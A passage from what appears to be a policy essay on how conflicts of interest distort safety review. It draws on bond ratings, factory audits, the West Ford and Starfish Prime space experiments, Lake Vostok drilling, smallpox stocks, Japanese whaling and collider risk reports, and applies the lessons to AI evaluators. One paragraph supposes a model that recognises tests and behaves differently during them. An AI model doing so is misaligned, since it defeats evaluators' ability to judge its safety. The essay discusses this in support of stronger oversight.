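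*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports the same researchers' follow-up studies of both motives for exaggeration. Other experiments have found more favourable results for disclosure, and some suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has a stake in this argument because he co-wrote the original study, but the objection is reasonable. Readers can ignore a report they know is a lie, but if they know only that its author might be biased, they have to guess the size of the bias, and the agents in Moore's experiments could not estimate even their own.

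Reputation might keep advisers honest without disclosure. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports an experiment in which advisers told clients how much jars of coins were worth and had a reason to inflate the value of one jar. It concludes that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition helps in that setting because the clients want the truth. In safety review, the paying client is often the developer, who may want a favourable report, so competition among reviewers could reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat.

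Disclosure is still useful because it lets outsiders investigate a tie and lets a reviewing body demand recusal. The experiments show only that it is a poor substitute for recusal.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A bond rating grades how likely the bond's issuer is to repay its debt. Rating agencies originally charged investors for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between the two dates as a natural experiment. Both agencies rated the same bonds, so Moody's ratings could serve as a benchmark for S&P's.

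S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to bonds issued between 1971 and 1974, when only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds with a larger potential conflict of interest, which were those likely to bring in higher fees or those with lower credit quality. In their 2011 summary, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

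The comparison rules out changes that affected both agencies, such as a recession. But S&P chose when to switch, and anything else that changed at S&P alone in 1974 could have had the same effect. The higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same period and finds that agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. Firms that received more optimistic ratings also later earned higher profits. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information.

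Both accounts may be partly right. Inside information would help most with low-quality bonds, so the rise in their ratings fits either account. The rise in ratings for bonds with high fees is harder to explain by better information alone. The contrary result is more interesting for AI, because a reviewer with no relationship to the developer may be impartial but know too little to be useful.

Ratings can also be biased when investors pay for them. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings were biased according to their investor clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied real ratings by Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds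 with higher yields. Some investors have a reason to want this, because capital rules let them set aside less money against losses on a high-yield bond if it has a good rating. Anyone who designs a fund to pay for AI reviews should therefore ask what the contributors want the reviews to conclude, since insurers, business customers and governments would each have their own interests.

### Which factory auditors find more violations

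Large Western brands often send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined what predicts how many violations these auditors report. According to a later summary by the same researchers (2021), the study analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Audit teams reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer if they had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or were all men.

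The result on payment agrees with those from Gujarat and the bond ratings, and it comes from a third industry and many countries. It is weaker evidence of bias than the Gujarat trial because the study counts reported violations, with no second visit to establish the true number. Suppliers were also not randomly assigned to pay, and those that paid may have differed from the others in ways that are hard to measure.

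The result on repeat visits matters most for AI. Auditors who know a factory should be better at finding its problems, so if they report fewer violations when they return, they may have grown more lenient. The factory may also have fixed what they found the first time. The Gujarat court treated familiarity as a danger when it barred auditors from auditing the same plant for more than three years. The limit did not prevent false reports, because plants could replace one lenient auditor with another. Rotation is more likely to help if someone other than the reviewed party chooses the replacement.

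The result for less experienced teams somewhat supports Brundage and colleagues' warning about excluding every expert with a stake in the industry. The factory data cannot show whether excluding these experts from AI reviews would lose more in skill than it gained in independence.

### What carries over to AI

The studies find bias in the same direction often enough to make it a sensible starting assumption for AI. A developer that chooses its evaluator and decides whether to invite it back has the same power over the evaluator that the Gujarat plants had over their auditors. But the fee is a smaller part of that power in AI, since even an unpaid evaluator such as METR depends on developers for access. Proposals to pool payment or randomly assign AI auditors would leave much of the conflict of interest in place if developers could still choose which evaluators see the model.

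The back-checks are harder to copy in AI. Two teams in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. AI has few agreed measurements of danger and hardly any legal limits. If a second evaluator finds more dangerous behaviour in a model, the first may have been dishonest, or may just have tried fewer ways of drawing it out.

Test results are easier to recheck for AI than for smoke, because a developer can save the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, whereas a chimney's output may have changed by the time the second team arrives. A regulator with access to the saved version could rerun a sample of the reported tests and catch an evaluator who had invented the results. That would not show whether they were the right tests. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution-control equipment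 that day, a problem the unannounced back-checks avoided. Rerunning a test would not avoid the similar problem in AI, because a model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them would give the same misleading result again.

The shortage of qualified evaluators is another problem. More Gujarat auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed, so each had something to lose by cheating. If only three organisations could evaluate a frontier model, a regulator that expelled one for leniency would lose a third of its evaluators. Random assignment would also keep sending the same evaluators back to the same developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it does in frontier AI. Longer assignments would make evaluators better informed but would give them more time to grow close to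 the developer.

Rewarding reviewers for accuracy is hardest when the harm is rare and extreme. The Gujarat researchers had thousands of readings and could rank auditors after one year. If a reviewer of frontier AI approves 30 hazardous runs and none ends in disaster, the chance of disaster on each approved run could still be nearly one in ten, at the 95 per cent confidence level and assuming the runs are independent. A bonus based on that record would mostly reward luck, and waiting for a longer record means accepting more of the risk.

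One way around this is to score reviewers on problems whose answers are already known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012) in which a monitor's employer makes random changes and checks whether the monitor reports them. A regulator could similarly plant weaknesses in a copy of a developer's safeguards. Success at finding planted weaknesses may not predict success at finding unexpected ones, but the regulator could easily identify a reviewer who regularly missed the planted ones.

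The Gujarat plants were also legally required to submit audits and could be closed if they didn't, yet about 30 per cent filed none in a given year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among those that failed to file under the old system. A voluntary scheme for AI developers has even less protection against the riskiest ones opting out. Developers that take part also need a reason to act on a bad report. The worst polluters in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, while plants just over the limit, which seldom faced a serious penalty, made no visible improvement.

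## How states have reviewed one another's hazardous experiments

Gujarat's regulator had authority over both the plants and their auditors and could cut off a plant's electricity, but no comparable authority exists over states. A government that plans an experiment with risks for other countries usually faces review by its own scientists, by committees on which it has a seat, or by nobody. Such reviews are well documented in four fields. The first is space, where the United States scattered copper needles in orbit and set off a nuclear bomb in the early 1960s. The others are Russia's drilling into a lake beneath the Antarctic ice, the American and Russian stocks of live smallpox virus kept for research, and Japan's killing of whales under permits from its own government.

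### Copper needles in orbit

In the late 1950s the US military feared that nuclear explosions at high altitude would cut off its long-distance radio. Engineers suggested putting hundreds of millions of copper wires, each about two centimetres long, into orbit, where they would form a belt that reflected radio signals. Astronomers worried that Project West Ford, as the plan came to be called, would brighten the night sky and interfere with radio telescopes. Barentine (2025), in *‘Setting Fire to the Last Forest’*, reconstructs how the government dealt with their objections. (He works for a firm called Dark Sky Consulting, so he is unlikely to be neutral about bright objects in orbit.)

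In 1959 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which was developing the needles, asked the Space Science Board of the US National Academy of Sciences for a review. The board set up a committee under Oswald Villard, a Stanford engineer, with three astronomers among its members. In April 1960 the committee sent the board a confidential report recommending that the Air Force end the project. Less than two months later it reversed its recommendation. Members had studied the needles further, but the board's chair, Lloyd Berkner, had also pressed them individually to drop their opposition. He believed that the military would launch anyway and that astronomers would have more influence if they cooperated.

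This kind of capture can happen without money, because reviewers who expect that refusing would achieve nothing may approve a project in exchange for a say in its details.

The astronomers did get that say through a second committee, made up of American astronomers under John Findlay, which advised on the project from July 1960. The Air Force then changed its plans for the rocket, which meant the needles might stay in orbit for more than 20 years instead of about seven. The committee urged the Air Force to wait until the rocket could reach the original orbit, and the launch slipped from May to October 1961.

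But the astronomers depended on the laboratory for their figures. One member, William Liller, published estimates of the effect on optical telescopes and warned that he could not check the assumed density and spread of the needles because details of the orbit and dispenser were still secret.

Astronomers abroad had less influence. In August 1961 the International Astronomical Union asked governments not to launch such experiments until it was beyond doubt that astronomy would not suffer. The White House had just promised to plan no further needle launches until scientists, including foreign ones, had assessed the results of the first. That promise did not cover the first launch, which went ahead on 21 October, but the needles failed to spread. In May 1962, after studying the results, the union's committee on West Ford dropped its opposition. A second attempt, in May 1963, partly succeeded.

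The forecasts for the second launch were largely accurate. British scientists had estimated that the belt would add about 2 per cent to the brightness of the night sky, and the figure was 1.6 per cent at the last firm sighting, about a week after the release. Most of the loose needles fell back to Earth around the predicted date. However, only 15 to 40 per cent of all the needles had separated, so the belt may have been faint partly because much of it never formed. The failed launch of 1961 bore out a warning by the Polish astronomer Władysław Turski that a partial failure could have unpredictable effects. By one estimate, about 750,000 needles from that launch were still in orbit in 1999, though they weighed only 60 grams in total.

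The test did no harm, but that was weak evidence that a full system would be harmless. Two astronomers at the Palomar Observatory calculated that a belt with 100 times the payload would at first be four times as bright as the natural night sky. Nobody found out whether the United States would have let astronomers block such a belt, because communications satellites soon made one unnecessary.

### The Starfish Prime test

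In spring 1962 the United States was preparing to explode nuclear bombs high above the Pacific. Leading British astronomers, including Bernard Lovell and Fred Hoyle, objected that nobody had properly consulted scientists abroad and that the tests might disturb the Van Allen belts, the zones of radiation around the Earth. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1962), President Kennedy responded by asking a group of prominent American scientists to assess the danger.

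The group expected the explosion to add only a modest number of electrons to the belts, in a thin shell, and expected most of them to disappear within hours or days. Time reported that James Van Allen, who had discovered the belts, was among the scientists who dismissed the foreign critics' fears. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1962), the President met the defence secretary, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission (which ran the weapons programme) and others on 20 June, and they agreed to carry out all the remaining Pacific tests.

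The largest explosion in space, Starfish Prime, followed on 9 July, with a yield of 1.4 megatons at an altitude of 400 kilometres. Six weeks later Van Allen told reporters that it had "considerably increased" radiation in the lower part of the belt. Another scientist quoted in the New Zealand Press Association's *Van Allen Says Radiation Greater* thought the new radiation might last for months or five years. Later measurements showed that high-energy electrons in the most durable part of the new belt survived for about 16 months on average.

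The radiation also damaged satellites. Pieper, who helped to compile the satellite measurements, described a rapid loss of power on three satellites, including Ariel, which carried British instruments. By later counts, seven satellites failed within months, mostly because of damage to their solar cells. Hoerlin (1976), in *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences*, acknowledged that the belt's intensity, its lifetime and the damage to satellites had all been unexpected. His admission is more credible because he wrote for Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and thought that the scientific gains had justified the tests.

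Bias may explain only part of the error. Two months after the explosion, a group of scientists overestimated how long the electrons would last by a factor of about 100, so the physics was hard to predict and errors could go either way. But the forecast before the test erred in the direction that suited the government. It relied partly on the three Argus tests of 1958, explosions in space with yields of only one or two kilotons, roughly a thousandth of Starfish Prime's. Even without a better forecast, an outside reviewer could have asked how far to trust such an extrapolation.

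### COSPAR's group and the duty to consult

An international body that might have asked that question was only two months old. On 9 May 1962 COSPAR, a non-governmental committee that coordinates space research, voted to create a Consultative Group on Potentially Harmful Effects of Space Experiments. The New Zealand Press Association's *Scientists Set Up ‘Watchdog’ Group* (1962) reported that the group would recommend for or against proposed experiments and send its views to scientific organisations and the United Nations. The group had no power to stop a launch. The vote was a response to proposals made the year before, so it did not refer directly to the American bomb tests.

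The group also needed states to tell it what they were planning. The National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) describes a 1961 declaration by COSPAR's parent organisation that launching countries should supply the information needed to judge possible contamination. A military programme had reasons to withhold some of that information.

The group gave more advice on the contamination of other planets. In 1964 it drew on a panel that included a NASA official and a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Both launching nations were therefore represented, but the panel's advice was still strict. According to COSPAR's *Contamination of the Moon and Planets*, the panel wanted the chance that a Mars lander carried even one living microbe kept below 1 in 10,000. The group urged launching nations to plan only fly-bys of Mars for the time being, and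 proposed that the United Nations declare the planet a temporary biological preserve.

The best explanation for this strictness is that contamination would have ruined the launching nations' own search for life. A nuclear test, by contrast, gave one country the military benefit, while much of the possible damage fell on everyone else's research. A member with an interest at stake can therefore be a demanding reviewer when the experiment would harm that interest.

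Governments made consultation a legal duty a few years later. In March 1962, when a United Nations committee had West Ford on its agenda, the American delegation had rejected any suggestion that it needed other countries' approval for its activities in space, or even had to consult them. The following year the General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles that included a rule on consultation, and Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty incorporated that rule. Barentine traces it partly to the astronomers' protests. A state must consult internationally before conducting an experiment if it has reason to believe the experiment could harmfully interfere with other states' peaceful activities in space. A state that fears interference from another state's experiment may request consultation.

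Neither part of the rule gives anyone a veto, and the state planning the experiment is the first to judge whether it has reason to expect harm. If the treaty had been in force in 1962, the American government could have cited its experts' forecast to argue that it had no duty to consult about Starfish Prime. A self-assessed duty is least useful when the forecast is badly wrong, which is when other states most need to be consulted. Other states could still have asked for talks, but the United States would not have had to wait for agreement before going ahead.

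### Drilling into Lake Vostok

Lake Vostok lies beneath about 3,750 metres of Antarctic ice, and any life in it may have been cut off from the surface for millions of years. Russian scientists drilled towards it using a hole filled with kerosene and Freon. If the fluid leaked into the lake, it could pollute the water and spoil the search for life. Russian and French scientists had earlier paused the drilling about 120 metres above the lake because of this risk.

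The Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol requires a state to write a comprehensive evaluation of any activity likely to have more than a "minor or transitory" impact, and to circulate a draft to the other parties. Russia presented its plan in 2001 and a draft evaluation in 2002. A group of experts from other countries prepared questions and comments, which Russia answered in a revised version in 2003.

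The reviewers were at a disadvantage because they mostly had to work from Russia's own account of its equipment. They also had no agreed standard to apply, whereas the auditors in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit. The National Academies noted in 2007 that nobody had set clear protocols for minimising contamination of lakes under the ice, beyond the treaty's general guidelines.

The parties also had reasons to be careful about setting precedents. Only states active in Antarctica can vote at the treaty's annual meetings, as the National Academies explain, and the environmental committee that examines draft evaluations is advisory. Every voting state can therefore expect others to examine its own projects one day. By 2007 plans for exploring another buried lake, Ellsworth, were already circulating. Reviewers who take turns in this way may go easy on one another. There was also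 some rivalry, since British and American researchers favoured a different technique, drilling with hot water.

No other state could refuse Russia permission to drill into Lake Vostok. In January 2005 a Russian authority allowed drilling to continue on the basis of a preliminary assessment. The Arctic and Antarctic Research Institute, which ran the Russian expedition, produced the final evaluation, *Water Sampling of the Subglacial Lake Vostok* (2010), and the institute's parent agency issued the permit. According to a paper Russia prepared for the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, the permit was issued on 23 November 2010, and Russia sent the English version of the evaluation to the other parties a week later. This met the requirement to circulate the document 60 days in advance, since drillers could not reach the water before February 2011.

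Those 60 days gave other governments time to read the evaluation, but Russia had already made its decision. The drillers ran out of time that season and reached the lake in February 2012. Four years later, Russia was still presenting evidence on the central objection, chemical contamination. According to the chronology *Lake Vostok Drilling Project*, Russia's 2016 paper reported that a layer of silicone at the bottom of the hole prevented contamination in laboratory experiments at a Moscow institute. The researchers also judged their method better than hot-water drilling. The finding may be correct, but the other parties needed it before the drill reached the lake.

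The review produced written answers and a public record. It is harder to say whether it delayed the drilling. Ten years passed between the draft evaluation and the breakthrough, but the drillers also had serious technical trouble with the ice near the lake.

### Who decides about smallpox

After smallpox was eradicated, two laboratories kept official stocks of variola, the virus that causes it: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk in Russia. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* describes a committee that oversees all research with the live virus, safety inspections of both sites and the distribution of the virus's DNA. This committee has more control than the space and Antarctic reviewers had.

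A scientific subcommittee can approve or reject individual proposals. According to WHO, every live-virus project it approved in 2013–14 extended existing work. That could reflect reluctance to open new lines of research or a habit of renewing old ones, and only the number of refusals would help to distinguish these explanations. The committee has also given the laboratories unwelcome instructions. For example, it wanted related viruses removed from the CDC's inventory and either stored separately or destroyed, according to WHO (2004).

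Representatives of the laboratories under review attend the meetings. WHO lists the director general of VECTOR and the head of the CDC's poxvirus branch as representatives, separately from members such as virologists from Spain and Japan. But the separation is not strict, since Inger Damon, the head of a CDC division, became a committee member in 2018, according to a National Academies biography. Few people outside these institutions have worked with live variola, so the committee would lose a lot of practical knowledge if it excluded their staff. The institutions would also lose the most if the committee recommended destroying the virus.

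The committee has advised by consensus that the laboratories should keep the virus for further research. In 2010 a separate, independent group reviewed the research programme, after the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, had asked for a major review. WHO's *Advisory Group of Independent Experts to review the smallpox research programme* (2010) explains that the variola committee first decided to commission a survey of the research. The independent group then worked from the committee's report, so it considered much the same evidence.

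CIDRAP's *Experts* reports that the group instead advised scientists and regulators to agree on ways to test vaccines and drugs without the live virus, in preparation for destroying the stocks. Until then, the laboratories would keep a limited number of strains, only for testing vaccines and drugs. The People's Health Movement, which campaigned for destruction, said the group had found no compelling public health reason to keep the virus. That is stronger than the recommendation, which accepted that regulators might still require tests on the live virus.

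One comparison cannot prove that the committee's ties affected its advice, because the two bodies may have read their tasks differently. But the independent group relied on the committee's own account and still put more weight on ending the programme. So new reviewers can give different advice even when they depend on old information. However, outsiders could not easily check the group's own independence. In 2010 the Third World Network, another campaign group, was still asking WHO to publish the group's membership for this reason.

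The independent advice did not lead to the virus's destruction. In 2011 the Health Assembly postponed the question for three years, and in 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus. Even if the assembly had voted to destroy it, the United States and Russia would have had to cooperate, because they hold the stocks.

### Japan's whaling permits

The international whaling convention allows a government to license its nationals to kill whales for scientific research and to decide how many they may kill. After the International Whaling Commission suspended commercial whaling in the 1980s, Japan used this exception to run research programmes in the Antarctic. Its second programme, JARPA II, began in 2005. A government must submit its proposed permits to the Commission's Scientific Committee before issuing them, but the committee can only comment.

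Scientists from the country that issues the permit sit on the Scientific Committee. According to a summary by the International Court of Justice, a new process, Annex P, later replaced Annex Y, the guidelines in force in 2005. Under Annex P, a workshop of invited experts examines the proposal first. A limited number of the programme's own scientists may attend as advisers, mainly to present the proposal and answer questions. This resembles the best arrangement in the earlier example of a five-member committee, where experts with a stake in the outcome taught their colleagues but did not vote. The full Scientific Committee, including the government's scientists, then discusses the experts' report.

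Under either set of rules, Japan could treat criticism as one side of a dispute. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* says that critics' objections were often dismissed as political, which made many scientists reluctant to take sides. Australia's government is not a neutral source, since it brought the case against Japan, but its scientists had used satellite tags, small tissue samples and photographs to gather much of the information that Japan said it had to kill whales to get.

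Australia sued Japan over its Antarctic whaling programme, JARPA II, in May 2010. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the programme's permits did not qualify for the research exception. The court declined to settle scientific or whaling policy or to define scientific research. It accepted that the programme broadly involved research, but found that the evidence did not show its design and implementation were reasonable for its stated aims. Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke whales a season, but killed only 103 in 2012–13 and still maintained that the research was useful. Judges don't need to be experts on whales to ask why the larger number was necessary.

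The International Court of Justice found the programme unlawful and ordered Japan to revoke the permits and grant no more under it. The court also found that Japan had met its duty to submit its plans for review. A state's compliance with this kind of review process is therefore poor evidence that its activity is acceptable.

The court included judges with ties to the states in the case. Of the 16 judges, one was Japanese and another was from New Zealand, which had intervened. Australia, which had no judge of its own, chose one for the case. The Japanese judge voted against the ruling and the other two voted for it. Without these three, the vote would have been 10 to 3. Balancing interested judges worked here because there were enough other judges to decide the case.

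Japan stopped JARPA II, but the judgment did not end its whaling. In November 2014 it proposed a new Antarctic programme that would kill 333 minke whales a year. An expert panel under Annex P reviewed the plan in February 2015 and concluded that Japan had not shown a need to kill whales for this research. Japan began the programme that December anyway. It also withdrew disputes over living marine resources from the court's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the Commission, gave up Antarctic whaling and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The judgment had a more lasting influence on the rules. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on Whaling under Special Permit* (2014) accepted that the judgment bound only the parties to the case but called it a "highly authoritative guide" to the research exception.

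### What made a difference

| Activity | Who could refuse permission | What the state did after review |
|---|---|---|
| West Ford | US government | Delayed the first launch to protect the planned orbit, then launched twice |
| Starfish Prime | US president | Went ahead on its own experts' forecast |
| Lake Vostok | Russian agency | Revised its evaluation, then drilled |
| Smallpox research | WHO subcommittee for each project; the United States and Russia in practice for destruction | Continued approved research and kept the virus |
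| JARPA II | Japanese government, until the court ruled | Stopped the programme, then started another |

Advisory reviewers succeeded most often when they asked for changes that left the state's main goal intact. The Air Force could still test its needles after waiting a few months for a better orbit, and Russia could still drill after answering questions. When reviewers objected to the activity itself, as the Villard committee did at first and the International Astronomical Union did in 1961, the state went ahead. The smallpox subcommittee had real control over individual experiments, but not over whether the virus should exist.

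Recusal alone would not have changed this pattern. The experts who criticised Japan's 2015 programme worked under rules that limited the programme's scientists to an advisory role, and their conclusion still had no force. Independent reviewers of Starfish Prime, however, might have made a difference even without a veto, because the government had asked for a forecast and a more cautious one could have affected its decision. Independence is more useful when the decision-maker is uncertain than when it has already decided.

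The court in the whaling case could order Japan to stop, and Japan had not chosen the judges. But this depended on conditions that the other cases mostly lacked. Japan had accepted the court's jurisdiction, the convention set a legal limit that judges could apply, and Australia was willing to pay for a long case and had relevant research of its own. Even then, judgment came almost four years after Australia sued and nine years after the whaling programme began. A court this slow could punish an explosion or a single hazardous training run, but could prevent one only by issuing an interim order first. It is better suited to programmes that repeat the same activity every year.

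### The limits of these cases

These cases are well known because the state announced its plans and somebody objected in public. They are not a representative sample of hazardous experiments by states, and studying only them makes states look more open to review than they are. The United States carried out the Argus tests in secret, and many scientists did not know about them until later, so no outside review could take place. In 1961 an editor at *Science* wrote that outsiders would almost certainly not have noticed West Ford either if the government had kept it secret.

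Other gaps in the record could make review look weaker than it is. Governments that drop a plan after private criticism, or never propose an experiment because they expect objections, leave little evidence for historians. Cases that reach an international court are also likely to be ones where the state has already refused to compromise. Nobody knows how many experiments are missing from the record, so it is unclear whether the known cases make review look stronger or weaker overall.

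The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one rule. West Ford and Starfish Prime come closest to a matched pair, since the same government relied on American scientists to forecast the effects of both within about two years. The West Ford forecast was roughly right, and the Starfish Prime forecast was badly wrong. But West Ford was discussed openly for years, while the review of Starfish Prime took weeks. West Ford also released only about 30 kilograms of copper needles and binder, whereas Starfish Prime was a far larger explosion than any earlier one at such a height. The longer review may have produced the better forecast, or the needles may have been easier to predict.

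## How laboratories and industries have reviewed their own hazards

Laboratories and industries, like governments, have judged the dangers of their own projects. Two physics laboratories commissioned reports on whether their new machines could destroy the Earth. The US agency that funded much of the early research in genetic engineering also wrote its safety rules. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and Boeing employees certified parts of Boeing's aircraft on the government's behalf. The nuclear inspections have a much better reputation than Boeing's certification work, but some of the usual explanations for the difference are weaker than they look.

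### The Brookhaven review

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a magazine article about the collider brought letters from readers who feared that the machine would create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he mentioned that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks that might convert ordinary matter it touched into more of the same. Wilczek thought a disaster implausible, but his letter alarmed people.

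Brookhaven National Laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to write a report. All four had research funding from the Department of Energy, which owned the laboratory. During the review, its chair, Robert Jaffe, told a student newspaper that the safety question was "absurd" and that Marburger feared for the laboratory's reputation if he ignored it. Brookhaven announced the reassuring result in its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* on 6 October 1999, two days after it celebrated the collider's commissioning.

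For RHIC to create a dangerous strangelet, a collision would have to produce one, it would have to be stable even as a tiny lump, and it would need a negative charge, so that it attracted atomic nuclei instead of repelling them. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) gave reasons to doubt each condition. It also cited evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. The Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface, while 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions were planned for RHIC's first ten years.

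The comparison with cosmic rays is weak in one respect, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the lunar soil at high speed and might break up, whereas a collider could produce one almost at rest. Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, therefore looked at collisions in open space. Stars would eventually absorb any slow strangelets from these collisions, and a dangerous one would make its star explode. Astronomers see too few such explosions for dangerous strangelets to be common.

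CERN might have gained from a delay at Brookhaven, but it was planning a similar experiment and would have faced the same objection. Both teams concluded that RHIC was safe, but each found a substantial weakness in the other's calculations. Readers can still learn from experts who share an interest if they read the experts' arguments as well as their conclusions.

### How small a risk is small enough?

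The sharpest criticism came from Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge. Busza and colleagues had written that the Moon's survival left a "comfortable margin of error" even on some less favourable assumptions. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) calculated that, on one of those assumptions, the evidence showed only that RHIC's chance of destroying the Earth over ten years was no more than about 1 in 10,000. The Moon's survival made an almost certain disaster implausible, but at a risk of 1 in 10,000 the Moon would still have had about a 37 per cent chance of surviving until now.

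CERN's physicists had a much lower cap, 2 in 100 million. For a world population of six billion, that still allows 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that anyone would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. Working from official limits on radiation risk, he argued that the cap should be about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even without counting future generations.

Kent stressed that these figures are upper bounds and that the real risk could be zero. He also accepted that stricter limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments. His argument was mainly about who should choose the limit. Physicists picked by the laboratory had applied their own idea of an acceptable risk, which the public might not share.

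After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven committee withdrew its reassuring phrases and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. It also improved its calculation by a factor of ten and maintained that the theoretical arguments were enough on their own. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response. But as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the committee's original report, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version.

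Kent's published paper also contained a mistake, doubling the committee's worst-case figure. He corrected it only in 2015, after a lawyer, Eric Johnson, queried it. CERN had supported Kent financially while he did the work, so reviewers with ties to a laboratory do not always review it favorably.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's management commissioned two safety reports on its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), published in 2003 and 2008. The second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, had five authors, four of whom worked at CERN. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Counting collisions with all the stars in the visible universe, the total was equivalent to about 10³¹ programmes.

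This was the physicists' best reply to the kind of objection Kent had raised, because the margin was far larger than the Moon's. The report also addressed the difference in speed between black holes made by cosmic rays and any made by the LHC. Most physicists expect microscopic black holes to evaporate at once. If they did not, a fast one made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC could stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and these stars have survived far longer than they could have if such black holes were dangerous.

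The president of CERN's council of member states then asked the council's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. According to Braun-Munzinger, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues, in *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, a panel of five examined the report and the longer paper on black holes supporting it. CERN Courier's *CERN Council looks forward to imminent start-up of the LHC* (2008) calls the five independent and reports that all 20 members of the committee approved their conclusion. The panel had the expertise and included a Nobel laureate, but one of the five, Peter Braun-Munzinger, was a leading member of ALICE, an experiment at the LHC.

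In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson compares CERN to a drug company that brings a product to market after a review by its own staff. The comparison is a little harsh, since anyone could check the published calculations, which is rarely true of a company's data. His point about incentives is better. A physicist who objected and turned out to be wrong would be ridiculed, and one who stopped the machine could never prove it had been dangerous.

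### When the safety argument itself is wrong

A reviewer can check every line of a report and still miss a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why this matters so much when the reported risk is tiny. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

The report estimates only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this chance is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from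 the chance of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1 to 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, so one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the rate of serious errors. The CERN physicists' argument about RHIC had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of failing.

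The formula does not give a value for P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. The machine can be safe even if the argument is wrong, and someone who puts this chance at one in a billion will not worry about the second half of the sum. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what value to use. They calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the value would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument. A physicist might answer that the lack of any known mechanism for disaster is such an argument. The formula shows that a reported risk of one in a billion leaves out the risk from a flawed argument, but it does not establish that the true risk is one in a million.

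Extremely small risk estimates mean little, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is bound to be much larger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), for example, mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, an author of the LHC report, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

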